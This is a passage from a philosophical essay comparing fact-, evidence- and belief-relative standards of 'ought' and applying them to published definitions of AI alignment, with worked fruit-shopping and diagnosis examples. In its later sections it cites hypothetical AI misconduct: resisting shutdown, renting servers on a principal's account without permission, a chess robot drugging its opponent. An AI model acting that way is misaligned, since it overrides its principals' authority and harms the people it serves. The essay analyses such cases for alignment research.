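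Kiesewetter can easily explain why Jill ought to read the journals, since her evidence tonight suggests that reading might do John a lot of good. He also needs to explain how reading can be a way of answering her question. He can't say that she ought to act on the best evidence she *could* have by tomorrow, because the journals might contain nothing useful, while a former colleague, whom Jill has no reason to ring, discovered the answer a few days ago. Jill would then have an obligation that she could never responsibly fulfil, even if she did the sensible thing at every step.

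So he revises the view to *dynamic perspectivism*. As of tonight, on this view, Jill ought to do tomorrow whatever would be right given the evidence she would have by then if she looked for it as she ought to. If the journals would identify the cure, it is already true tonight that she ought to give it tomorrow, and she finds this out by reading them. If she instead goes to bed and wakes too late to look, from then on she ought to give the safe drug.

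The definition uses one "ought" to explain another, which threatens a regress. But when the question is what Jill ought to do right now, she has no time to look for more evidence, so the answer depends on the evidence she already has. The dynamic view also gives a sensible account of negligence. If a doctor neglects to read the journals one night and prescribes the safe drug the next morning, she is right to prescribe it, but she was wrong not to read the journals.

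The colleague's help remains a puzzle, because he may know something that Jill could never have found out herself, in which case telling her doesn't help her discover what she already ought to do. Kiesewetter concedes this, but says that the colleague serves another of Jill's concerns by giving her better information with which to do John good. He compares belief. Someone who knows that a fair coin has landed, but not how, should not believe that it landed heads or that it landed tails, although one of the two is true. Caring about the truth means following the evidence. In the same way, what is objectively good is the ideal Jill strives for, while her evidence determines what she ought to do.

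This is a large concession, because Kiesewetter criticised other replies for losing the idea that advisers help to answer the agent's own question, and he now gives up part of that idea himself. Objectivists can fairly say that the objective good now explains much of what they wanted the objective "ought" to explain. Mason would not object, because she thinks we could replace talk of what is objectively right with talk of what is *best*, a notion she finds useful mainly for learning from mistakes.

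Kiesewetter still rejects objectivism, because he thinks it is irrational to conclude that one ought to do something and not intend to do it. If Jill is an objectivist, she has to conclude that she ought not to give John the safe drug, since she cannot do what she ought if she gives it. If she is also rational, she will intend not to give it, and so will accept an even chance of killing John in order to cure his skin condition. Unlike Zimmerman's argument, which needed a premise about conscientious people, this one needs only the premise that rational people act on their conclusions about what they ought to do.

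An objectivist can avoid this objection by saying that a different "ought" governs intention, much as Graham does with his pragmatic "should". But then objectivism no longer answers Jill's question. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had defended objectivism for decades, later tried a compromise on which "ought" depends, roughly, only on facts that are or could be available to some human being. Kiesewetter replies that Jill might know that a stranger she cannot reach has identified the cure, in which case Thomson's compromise would push her towards the same gamble.

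### Whether the objective "ought" explains the subjective one

Even if Jill cannot use the objective "ought" to decide what to do, it might still explain the subjective "ought". *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question* (Dorsey 2012) illustrates this with a murder trial. Trustworthy witnesses and strong physical evidence point to Dave, and he goes to prison. Much later, Miles confesses that he framed Dave. Most people would say that those who punished Dave made the right decision on their evidence but did the wrong thing. Nobody blames them, because they were aiming at what would have been right if their beliefs had been correct. So the content of the subjective verdict seems to come from the objective one.

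On the usual account of this, which Dorsey calls the traditional view, a person subjectively ought to do whatever she would objectively have to do if her beliefs were true. Jill's case is a counterexample. Her beliefs *are* true, so the formula implies that she ought to choose one of the risky drugs. Dorsey's more general objection is that what someone subjectively ought to do should depend on the balance of her subjective reasons, just as what she objectively ought to do depends on the balance of her objective reasons, the facts that count for and against each act. Otherwise her strongest subjective reasons could favour one act while her subjective obligation required another. Any link between the objective and the subjective "ought" must therefore connect the two kinds of reason.

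Julia Driver likewise holds that what is right on the evidence depends on what is objectively best. Mason sees no need for this dependence. In her view, both kinds of "ought" depend on how good the outcomes are. An agent objectively ought to choose the option with the most goodness, and on the evidence ought to choose the most rational compromise between goodness and risk.

Wodak (2017), in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, tests the link between objective and subjective reasons. On a popular account, a proposition is a subjective reason for someone to act if she believes it and it would be an objective reason for her to act if it were true. For example, if Anna believes that a red pill would cure her, she has a subjective reason to take it even if she is wrong, because her belief, if true, would give her an objective reason to take it.

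The account copes less well with uncertainty. Carla will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill. She justifiably thinks it equally likely that the pill will cure her and that it will kill her painfully, and in fact it will kill her painfully. Wodak takes it as plain that she has a subjective reason to take the pill and no objective reason to. But it is hard to find a proposition that can be her subjective reason:

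- "The pill will cure me" would be an objective reason if it were true, but she doesn't believe it.
- "There is an even chance that the pill will cure me" is something she does believe. But if talk of such chances can be true at all, this is true. If it would be an objective reason if true, then it is one already, and Carla has none. An adviser who knew what the pill does would give her estimate no weight at all.

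Eric Vogelstein relaxes the account so that any positive credence is enough. "The pill will cure me" then qualifies. But people have some tiny credence in almost anything, so they would have subjective reasons to do almost anything, as Vogelstein accepts. Wodak also thinks this account picks the wrong reason, because Carla's choice is justified by the fact that the pill *might* cure her.

His other main case doesn't depend on probability. Emiliano, a student who cares only about giving correct answers, has to name a true philosophical theory in an exam. A reliable friend has told him that there are no objective reasons, which is what error theory holds, so he names error theory. He surely had a subjective reason to give that answer. But if the theory were true, nothing would be an objective reason for anything, including his answer.

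Schroeder had himself proposed a version of the popular account. In *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*, Schroeder (2018) replies to the problem about probability by changing what can count as an objective reason. Bernadette orders a gin and tonic and has a credence of 0.2 that her glass contains petrol, so she sensibly puts it down. Her reason seems to be that the glass is 20 per cent likely to contain petrol. On the ordinary picture no such fact exists, since the glass simply contains petrol or doesn't. Schroeder adopts *expressivism* about words like "likely". On this view, to believe that the glass is 20 per cent likely to contain petrol is just to have a credence of 0.2 that it does, and no fact independent of everyone's perspective makes that belief true or false. That the glass is 20 per cent likely to contain petrol can still be a reason, and people with Bernadette's information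 will count it as an objective one.

It follows that judgements about objective reasons vary with the information of whoever is judging. Schroeder thinks that this is an advantage and shows why with a cleaner version of Kolodny and MacFarlane's adviser who knows how the water will flow. Xiao may keep the contents of one of four envelopes. She knows that the first contains $4,000 and that the others contain $5,000, $6,000 and nothing, in an order she doesn't know. Ying also knows that the $5,000 is in the second envelope. Zach knows everything. Here is what each envelope is worth in expectation to each of them:

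| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Xiao should take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | $4,000 | $3,667 | $3,667 | $3,667 | the first |
| Ying | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | the second |
| Zach | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $0 | the third |

Ying's judgement is good advice, but neither the objective nor the subjective standard yields it. It ignores Xiao's beliefs, and it favours the second envelope, which Ying knows is not in fact the best one. With more envelopes and more friends, there could be any number of such intermediate judgements. On Schroeder's account, all three people are judging what Xiao objectively ought to do, and each treats the likelihoods he or she accepts as reasons. Ying must not argue that Xiao ought not to take the second envelope because the $6,000 is in the third or the fourth, since such reasoning by cases fails here as it did with the miners.

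Schroeder argues that a more objective "ought" would be useless both for deciding and for advising, since Xiao and Ying each know that someone better informed would reject their choice. His account also seems to handle Carla's case, because a person who knows that the pill is lethal will not accept that it has an even chance of curing her, and so will not count this as a reason. His account doesn't obviously help with Emiliano's case.

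Schroeder's account relies on expressivism about likelihood, which he admits is controversial, though he hopes that some other theory could support it too. Someone could also agree that likelihoods are reasons but insist that the plain facts always outweigh them. And the account helps the person choosing more than anyone assessing the choice later, because an assessor who knows where the money was is in Zach's position and will reach the same verdict as old-fashioned objectivists.

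### Evidence against belief

Mason argues for the evidence-relative standard without relying on advice or guidance. She imagines a tennis player with three strategies. One is sure to win her plenty of points but lose her the match. Of the other two, one would bring a decisive win and the other a heavy defeat, but she doesn't know which is which. She should gamble on one of those two, because only winning matters in tennis. Mason calls a morality like this, in which everything short of the best outcome is worthless, "bestness fetishism".

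Ordinary concern for people's welfare is different, because a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one. Mason compares it to a company that wants its investment software to make as much money as possible. The company would be foolish to have the program always aim for the largest possible gain. She concludes that if what matters is the amount of goodness, the right act has to take account of risk.

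This requires weighing risks but leaves open whose estimate of them to use. According to Mason, the calculation needs beliefs about the situation, probabilities and values, and for each we could use either what the agent actually thinks or what it would be reasonable for her to think. Mason chooses what is reasonable for all three. She doesn't require perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational people would never get into many of the situations real people have to act in.

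The case for judging agents by their evidence rather than their beliefs is clearest when the beliefs have no basis. Suppose Jill wakes from a dream with a credence of 0.99 that a particular risky drug is the cure. With Feldman's values, her credence gives that drug an expected value of 98, against 75 for the safe one, so by the belief-relative standard she ought to prescribe it. But a dream is not evidence about drugs, so her evidence still supports even odds, and the drug's expected value is still 0. Most people would want her to be judged by the second calculation. Kiesewetter complains of the opposite problem, that the belief-relative standard lets people escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, even when they have overwhelming evidence for it.

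Mason lists four further objections that Zimmerman makes to subjectivism. Subjectivism implies that people can always discover their obligations by introspection, that someone with no beliefs about what is best has no obligations, and that Hitler acted rightly if he was sincere. It may also imply that people ought to do impossible things because they believe they can do them.

These objections don't all apply to the same view. The one about Hitler counts against Ross's "double dose" of subjectivity but not against the belief-relative standard. The one about impossible acts also counts against evidence-relative standards because, as Kiesewetter admits, evidence can mislead people about what they are able to do. He suggests considering only the options they really have.

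A subjectivist can say that Jill's mistake was trusting the dream, and that we should criticise that rather than the prescription. Once she is nearly certain, she can see no reason to deny John a complete cure. That is a good defence of her sincerity, but the prescription is still what endangers John. Kiesewetter understands available evidence as the facts that a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. By that definition, Jill had the evidence to know better when she wrote the prescription, though this is harder to say of an agent that has no such capacities.

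Holly Smith's case of Harry, a doctor who knows only that doing nothing fails to maximise expected value, shows that an agent may be unable to use the evidence-relative standard. Zimmerman advises such an agent to do whatever is best on the evidence, whether or not she knows what that is. He admits that this is unhelpful, but says he adopted the standard because the drug case had shown the fact-relative one to be false, not because it would be helpful.

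Smith thinks this misstates what happened. If Jill had been omniscient, nobody would have had a reason to introduce the evidence-relative standard, which became plausible only because she could use it when she couldn't use the other. Smith's argument is the stronger one here. Mason, who agrees with Zimmerman about the standard, doesn't base her argument for it on guidance either.

### Guidance that an agent can always use

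Subjectivists can press this point against both rivals. Mason describes them as worrying about how we can hold people responsible for not following an instruction that they could not follow. Prichard's careful driver has only what she thinks about the traffic to go on at the junction, so she may be unable to follow an instruction that depends on anything else.

The advantage is clear when an agent is unsure what her evidence is. Suppose Jill half remembers reading that one of the risky drugs is the cure, but can't recall whether she read it in a clinical trial or an advertisement. Suppose also that the trial would support a credence of 0.95, making the drug worth 90, while the advertisement would support only 0.5, making it worth nothing. If the evidence-relative standard counts what she actually read, it requires the risky drug if she read the trial and the safe drug if she read the advertisement,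 and she can't tell which she read. The belief-relative standard depends only on her present state of mind. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely, her overall credence is 0.725 and the risky drug is worth 45, so she should prescribe the safe one.

But she may be just as unsure of her own beliefs. People don't hold credences as exact numbers, and Jill might be unable to say whether her confidence in a drug is nearer 0.8 or 0.95. At 0.8 the drug's expected value is 60 and she should avoid it, but at 0.95 it is 90 and she should prescribe it. She could average over her guesses about her confidence, but she might be unsure of those guesses too. This uncertainty often matters little. If she is hesitating between 0.87 and 0.88, on either side of the threshold of 0.875, the wrong choice loses only one point of expected value. Harry is worse off because he has no idea how likely the outcomes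 are. If he has no credences at all, the belief-relative standard doesn't settle what he ought to do, and he needs some further rule, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. The belief-relative standard can be used more often than its rivals, but not always.

### Ignorance of what is valuable

Mason also imagines someone who knows roughly how things will turn out but is unsure whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good consequences. Ross would tell her to do what she thinks morally most suitable, but she doesn't know what is most suitable. Mason says that an instruction to follow one's conscience guides action only in a very weak sense, and that a useful instruction needs some objective content.

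One way to supply this content is to treat doubt about values like doubt about facts. Suppose a cook knows all the facts about fish but is unsure whether killing one matters morally. A lentil dish is worth 75, and a fish dish is worth 100 if killing the fish doesn't matter and −100 if it is seriously wrong. These are the numbers from the drug case, so she should cook the fish only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that killing it doesn't matter. A second cook, who has no moral doubts but suspects that the fish is poisonous, would do the same calculation. It seems odd to count the second cook's doubt but not the first's.

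William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this kind of reasoning in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. They argue that when moral theories can be compared, a person should weight how strongly each theory favours an option by their credence in that theory, then choose the option with the highest total. Zimmerman's standard also allows for uncertainty about values, but Smith notes that most other advocates of the evidence-relative view have not followed him.

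The main difficulty is comparing the theories. Mason imagines a deity who tells us which acts are more wrong than others, but not by how much. Nobody could use that ranking to decide how much risk of a grave wrong to accept in order to avoid a slight one. A cook who divides her confidence between two moral theories has a similar problem if she has no way to weigh a wrong under one theory against a wrong under the other.

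Elizabeth Harman rejects the parallel between the two cooks. In her 2015 essay *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* she argues that a person's moral beliefs and credences usually make no difference to what she ought to do, even subjectively. On her view, someone who harms others because he sincerely accepts a terrible moral view is to blame, while someone who harms them through an innocent factual mistake is not. If moral credences fixed what people subjectively ought to do, a sincere fanatic would be doing what he subjectively ought to do, and it would be hard to explain why he is to blame.

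This is a strong objection to using whatever moral credences an agent happens to have. It is weaker against Zimmerman, who counts only the credences that the evidence supports, since a fanatic's evidence presumably doesn't support his doctrine. But Zimmerman's version has to assume that there is evidence about what is valuable and that people generally have enough of it. Mason mentions an officer brainwashed by years in the army who orders a court martial, sincerely believing it is his duty. If everyone he trusts has told him the same thing, it is not clear what his evidence supports.

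Brian Weatherson (*Normative Externalism*, 2019) objects to the motive that moral hedging requires. A good doctor who worries that a drug might kill her patient is worrying about the patient. The hesitant cook, however, may already care about animals and her guests as much as she thinks they deserve. If she still hedges, it seems to be because she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire, as opposed to a *de re* desire for the particular things that are in fact right, such as helping the sick or telling the truth. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in regarding the *de dicto* desire as a kind of fetish. This seems too harsh. People who change their minds about animals often do so because they wondered whether their moral views were wrong, and it is hard to see how they could wonder about that without caring about the answer.

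The objection has even less force against those who act for someone else. A solicitor may be unsure whether his client cares more about a quick settlement or about keeping the house. For his purposes this is uncertainty about what is valuable, but it is also uncertainty about a fact, what the client wants. He can hedge or ask without any dubious motive, and much of his job is to want whatever the client wants because the client wants it. An AI system that is unsure what its principal wants is in the same position, so Harman's and Weatherson's arguments don't apply to its uncertainty. They do apply when the principal's wishes might be wrong.

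## Which standard definitions of an aligned AI adopt

An AI system that acts for a principal can go wrong by misunderstanding the facts of the situation or by misunderstanding what the principal wants. In the drug case nobody doubts that John wants to get better, so the three standards differ only in how they treat Jill's ignorance of the drugs. Anyone who defines an aligned AI also has to decide how to judge an AI that doesn't know what its principal wants, and may treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. Few authors state their choice outright, but it is usually clear from their wording.

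### Two questions and four formulas

Choosing a standard means deciding whether to judge what the AI does by the actual state of the world or by the AI's credences about it, and whether to judge it by what the principal actually wants or by the AI's credences about that.

Here *a* is an act, *w* is a way the world might be, and *u* is a set of preferences the principal might have, so *u*(*a*, *w*) is how good *a* would be for her in world *w* if those were her preferences. The actual world is *w*₀ and her actual preferences are *u*₀. The AI's credence in each possible world is *p*(*w*), and its credence in each set of preferences is *q*(*u*). Σ means a sum over every possibility that the AI has a credence about. Each pair of answers gives a formula, and the right act is the one that maximizes it.

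| | What the principal really wants | The AI's credences about what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | *u*₀(*a*, *w*₀) | Σ *q*(*u*) × *u*(*a*, *w*₀) |
| The AI's credences about the world | Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*₀(*a*, *w*) | Σ *p*(*w*) × *q*(*u*) × *u*(*a*, *w*) |

An evaluator can judge an AI by the facts or by the AI's credences, both about the world and about what its principal wants. The fact-relative standard uses the facts for both, and the belief-relative standard uses the AI's credences for both. A *hybrid* common in the literature uses the AI's beliefs about the world but the principal's real wishes. Hardly anyone defends the reverse, which would use the facts about the world but the AI's beliefs about what its principal wants.

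The usual example comes from Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, imagines an AI that thinks its principal likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when she really prefers oranges. Let the AI's credence that she prefers apples be 0.8. To give it a mistake about the world too, suppose that only one of two places is open today, the market or the supermarket, and that there is time for one trip. The AI's credence that the market is the open one is 0.7, but in fact it is the supermarket. Her favourite fruit is worth 10 to her, the other fruit 4, and no fruit 0. The four possible trips then come out like this:

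| Trip | Fact-relative | Hybrid | True world, AI's credences about her wishes | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, apples | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 6.16 |
| Market, oranges | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3.64 |
| Supermarket, apples | 4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 2.64 |
| Supermarket, oranges | 10 | 3 | 5.2 | 1.56 |

To get the 6.16, for instance, take the expected value of apples given her uncertain tastes, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and multiply it by the 0.7 chance that the market is open. (This assumes that the AI's credences about the shops and about her tastes are independent of each other.)

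A different trip is best in each column. The AI went to the market for apples and returned with nothing, and going there was the right choice only by the belief-relative standard.

The evidence-relative standard uses the same formulas with different credences. Suppose the AI had a message from last week in which the principal said she was tired of apples, and this evidence supported a credence of only 0.2 that she prefers them. Replacing 0.8 with 0.2 in the last column makes oranges from the market the best choice, at 6.16. The AI's judgment about her wishes would then be wrong given its evidence, while its judgment about the shops would be wrong only given the facts.

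### Trying to do what the principal wants

Christiano calls the AI in his example aligned. He defines an AI as aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he gave the same account and called the property intent alignment.

Christiano's list of the ways an aligned AI may fail includes both kinds of mistake. The AI may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the operator would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano says he is making "a statement about the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability", so an assistant who learns more about the operator becomes a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

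He also says that he means the definition *de dicto*. The AI is trying to do whatever its principal wants, but it falsely believes that she wants it to buy apples. Read *de re*, the definition would require the AI to be trying to buy oranges, which is what she actually wants, and it isn't. Christiano thinks the *de re* reading is defensible but less useful, because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Readers of the post disputed at length his judgement that these problems are less urgent.

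Christiano therefore uses the belief-relative standard for both questions, and also for whether the AI should ask which fruit she prefers. That depends on the AI's best guesses about how much she cares, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be, and it can get this wrong and still be aligned.

Christiano's definition does not require the AI's beliefs to be well founded and gives no direct weight to evidence, but an AI's neglect of evidence can reveal something about what it is trying to do. Someone trying to please a friend reads her messages. If the AI never looked at last week's message because it didn't care what was in it, that counts against its being aligned, but failing to understand the message because of limited ability does not.

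Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody has settled what it means for an AI to try to do something. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer an AI's aims from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and they don't generally aim at it. He finds the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome, and says that working out its meaning is part of the alignment problem. He adds that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with the operator, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned. In the interview with Filan, he said more bluntly that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want. Taken literally, that would make a pocket calculator misaligned, so his earlier caution seems better.

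He also does not mention maximising anything. Trying to do what someone wants is a looser idea than choosing the act with the highest expected value, and it is unclear what counts as trying when the AI deliberately picks an option it knows is second best.

### The principal's real wishes and the AI's beliefs about the world

Many people would forgive the AI for going to the wrong shop but not for bringing the wrong fruit, because they want a system that knows what is good for them and does its best with the facts it has. This is the hybrid standard, which favours buying oranges from the market.

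Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, gives a very demanding definition in *Total alignment* (2016), an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. There, an advanced agent counts as totally aligned only if it can tell exactly how good any clearly described outcome would be, and can therefore put an exact "subjective value" on each action open to it. By value he means whatever we really do, or really should, want from an AI. Such an agent can't be wrong about how good it is for the principal to have an orange, but it can be wrong about whether a trip to the market will produce one. He calls the value of an action "subjective" because it depends on the agent's own probabilities.

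Yudkowsky then adds two conditions under which the agent's estimates would also be well calibrated from our point of view. First, the agent must not systematically underestimate the probability of bad outcomes or overestimate that of good ones. Second, its search must not bias its choice toward plans it has overrated, which tends to happen when an agent compares thousands of plans and takes the one with the highest estimate. These conditions bring the hybrid closer to the evidence-relative standard, but the two still differ because an agent can be calibrated without using all its evidence. If each shop is open on half of all days, an AI that always gives each a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even if today's opening hours are in an unread email in its inbox.

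The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar ideal, without endorsing it as a goal, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses "complete alignment" for superintelligent AIs that fully share the values we would endorse in the limit of reflection, and perhaps our epistemic and philosophical views too. He allows that such an AI might share them only indirectly, by aiming at whatever that reflection would produce. The indirect version changes the standard, because an AI that aims at the result of our reflection may guess that result wrongly. Carlsmith doubts that we need complete alignment to get the main benefits of superintelligence.

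*Misaligned by Design* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of alignment for a classifier, such as one that diagnoses pneumonia. The classifier is internally aligned if the trained model does as well as possible on its loss function, the score that training optimises. It is externally aligned if the model, together with a rule for turning its output into a decision, maximises the human's expected utility.

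A system whose probabilities are all exactly right can still fail the doctor who uses it if it takes no account of what she cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she assigns a harm of 100 to missing a case of pneumonia and a harm of 10 to treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of pneumonia is above one in eleven. For a patient whose probability is 0.2, doing nothing has an expected harm of 20 and treatment an expected harm of 8. A system that reports only the likelier diagnosis would send this patient home.

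"Expected utility" does not specify whose expectation counts. If it is the model's own, external alignment is the hybrid standard. If it is an average over the actual patients, a model with badly wrong probabilities also fails, even though it acts optimally given those probabilities.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition has the same gap. *Human Compatible* (2019) calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be "expected to achieve our objectives". This means our actual objectives, not the machine's guess at them, so the AI that fetches apples falls short. But Russell doesn't specify whose expectation counts. If it is the machine's, his definition is the hybrid. If it is that of a reasonable observer with the available evidence, his definition is an evidence-relative version of the hybrid, which is probably the more natural reading of "can be expected". His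 proposal for building such machines differs from both, because he wants them to be uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. While they are learning, they have to act on credences about both questions. He seems to judge the machine by one standard and instruct it by another, which is consistent as long as nobody confuses the two.

Someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI has her own perspective. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models this case. The principal, who is the person delegating, and the AI both maximise expected utility, but their beliefs or utilities may differ, and the principal is unsure what the AI's are. She therefore evaluates delegation using her own credences, including those about what the AI would do.

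Suppose the principal thinks each shop equally likely to be open. If she goes herself, she can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. She thinks the AI has a 0.9 chance of choosing the right shop and, whichever shop it chooses, a 0.6 chance of looking for oranges rather than apples. Sending it is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4) = 6.84, so she should send it even though it may well be wrong about her wishes. If apples made her ill, and bringing them were worth −20, sending it would be worth 0.9 × (6 − 8) = −1.8 and she should go herself. The paper's notion of *valuing* an agent is much more demanding than preferring to send it on this errand, because it requires the principal to prefer delegation in every decision problem under consideration.

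When the AI and the principal have the same utility function, the model reduces to a purely epistemic case, in which only their beliefs differ. The apple-buying AI can be described this way, even though it pursues apples and she wants oranges. Her taste in fruit is a fact about the world, so we can include it among the facts that the AI is uncertain about. The AI then has exactly her utility function, "she gets the fruit she likes", and is mistaken about which fruit that is. Mathematically, summing over *w* and *u* separately is the same as summing over one longer list of possible worlds in which her tastes also vary. So whether the AI has the wrong values or a false belief can depend on how we write down the problem.

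For an AI that wants *de dicto* to please her, the longer list is the right one. With that list, the hybrid and belief-relative standards give the same answer. The two standards still differ for an AI that has a fixed idea of what to bring and wouldn't change it if it learned that she disagreed.

### Judging by behaviour and results

Yudkowsky's general definition of the field is much closer to the fact-relative standard than his definition of total alignment is. *AI alignment* describes the research topic as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Any mistake that leads to a bad outcome falls within this topic, whether the AI was wrong about chemistry or about human wishes. He uses "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea still under debate, not for one principal's preferences, so a system that faithfully served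 a malicious principal would fail. He defends the breadth of the definition by comparing AI to bridges. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. But this breadth makes it hard to tell a failure of alignment from any other failure.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish two problems in *Alignment of Language Agents*. The behaviour alignment problem, which they take from Jan Leike and colleagues, is to create an agent that behaves as a human wants. The intent alignment problem is to create one that *intends* to do what a human wants. An AI that brings back no fruit has not behaved as the principal wanted, although it may have intended to. Kenton and colleagues hope that solving intent alignment would prevent the most damaging behaviour, because any remaining failures would come from mistakes rather than malice.

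They also describe two ways of dividing the behaviour problem into parts, and the AI's errors in the fruit example are classified differently under each. One way is to get the agent's intentions right and then make it competent. Both errors are then failures of competence, since the AI meant well throughout. The other way is to define an objective that captures what the human wants and then optimise for it. On that division, a system that pursues apples has the wrong objective, while going to the closed market is a failure to optimise. After the same shopping trip, a team using the first division can report that its AI is aligned but needs better information, while a team using the second can report a misspecified objective.

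"What the principal really wants" can also mean several things. Kenton and colleagues list the candidates that the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered in 2020: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being and societal values. If the principal absent-mindedly writes "apples" when she means oranges, giving her apples follows her instruction, while giving her oranges follows her intention. If she hasn't noticed that oranges upset her stomach, her informed preference may be for apples. Judging an AI right or wrong by the principal's true preferences therefore requires choosing among these candidates, even when nobody disputes the facts.

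Two recent works prefer a standard that an observer can check without knowing how things turned out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) contrasts two uses of "misalignment". In the first, a system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from a specified target, such as a user's or developer's intentions. The paper finds this use in 2026 definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both definitions count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. In the second, which the paper finds in a 2025 work by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a system can be misaligned because of harmful results for individuals or society.

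*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends fixing the target beforehand, since otherwise people can reconstruct it to fit whatever happened. It also points out that judging by results leaves the time horizon unclear. For example, an AI might advise its principal to keep shares that lose a third of their value in one year and then double over the next five. The advice would be judged bad after one year but good after six.

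This is a sensible rule for avoiding hindsight, but it differs from the belief-relative standard because its target is what the developer or user actually intended. An AI that sincerely misread that intention has still departed from it, so an evaluator who follows the rule will excuse an unlucky outcome but not a misunderstanding. The rule is also practical, because an evaluator can compare a log of actions with a list of permissions but can't easily find out the AI's credences.

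Carlsmith similarly says an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in power-seeking behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seeking unauthorised resources, that neither its user nor its designer intended. As he words it, the AI's beliefs about their intentions make no difference. An AI that rents extra servers on its principal's account because it mistakenly thinks she would approve has therefore gone rogue by Carlsmith's definition, though it can be perfectly aligned by Christiano's.

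Carlsmith acknowledges that developers' intentions can be unclear. Their specification, read literally, might tell the AI to lie in a situation they never considered. For the cases that worry him, he thinks it is enough to ask what the developers would have strongly rejected after a little reflection. He doesn't require the intentions to be good. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it hasn't gone rogue by his definition, although it badly fails Yudkowsky's test.

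### Tracing failures to the AI's objectives

An evaluator can also ask *why* an AI failed, and count only some causes as misalignment. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) begins with impact alignment, which an agent has if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. This standard is fact-relative, though the bar is lower than in the formulas above, since fetching the less popular fruit is hardly a bad action. Hubinger then defines an agent as intent aligned if the optimal policy for its *behavioural objective* is impact aligned. The behavioural objective is what the agent appears to be optimising for. More exactly, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from actions, would recover from the agent's behaviour. Hubinger explains that the optimal policy is how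 the agent would behave if it never made mistakes.

Suppose that apples make the principal seriously ill. The AI doesn't know this and brings her some. That is a bad action, so the AI isn't impact aligned. To find out whether it is intent aligned, we imagine the same AI without its mistakes. If its objective is to bring her what she wants, the faultless version brings oranges, so the AI is intent aligned. If its objective is to bring apples, the faultless version brings apples more efficiently, so the AI isn't intent aligned.

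Hubinger thus reaches much the same verdicts as Christiano by applying the fact-relative standard to an idealised AI. His method requires that we be able to tell which objective the AI has, and a single trip to buy apples is consistent with both objectives. Only the AI's behaviour in other circumstances, such as after it learns that apples make her ill, can show which one it has. Hubinger avoids this problem by assuming *perfect* inference, but an evaluator with a few hundred test runs can't make that assumption.

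Idealising the AI can also mean judging it misaligned when it has never done anything wrong. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagined a robot that optimises for beating him at chess. A weak robot would just look for good moves, but a strong one might work out how to drug his tea. Hubinger responded by rewording his definition to refer to optimal policies. Under that wording the weak robot is not intent aligned, because it has the same objective as the strong one and lacks only the ability to cause harm by pursuing it.

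Hubinger claims that intent alignment together with *capability robustness*, which means performing well on one's behavioural objective even in unfamiliar conditions, implies impact alignment. A reviewer doubted this, giving the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI and causes a catastrophe. The reviewer did not know in what sense she lacks capability robustness. If performing well means getting good results, she performed terribly, and the implication holds. But if it means choosing well given what she could have known, she may have performed perfectly, and the implication fails. Hubinger needs the first, fact-relative reading, which requires "capability" to include knowing everything that turns out to matter.

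Carlsmith had earlier proposed a similar definition, which counts behaviour as misaligned when it is unintended and arises specifically from problems with the AI's objectives. If an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it was wrong about a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. He admitted that he had no rigorous way to tell whether a failure came from the AI's objectives or from something else.

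Carlsmith's footnote to the example, which he credits to Christiano, shows how hard that is. Suppose an AI is trying to make money and is convinced that a share will rise when it is about to fall. It buys the share and makes a loss. If it had been trying to *lose* money, with the same false belief, it would have bet against the share and made a profit. Given its beliefs, its owner would have preferred it to have the opposite objective, yet we would still say that the AI trying to make money has the right one. Carlsmith concluded that calling it aligned relies on a common-sense view of which objectives and capabilities we hope to see together. That seems right, and it means we can't evaluate an objective only by asking which one would have produced the best results in a particular case.

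### Intention inside the agent's own model of the world

Christiano says that nobody has a precise account of what it is for an AI to intend something, and so do Kenton and colleagues. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one that depends on what the agent believes. It represents the situation as a diagram of variables, with arrows for causes. Some variables are matters of chance, one is the agent's decision, and some are its utility. Such a diagram can show either how things are or how the agent believes they are, and the paper defines intention using the agent's beliefs.

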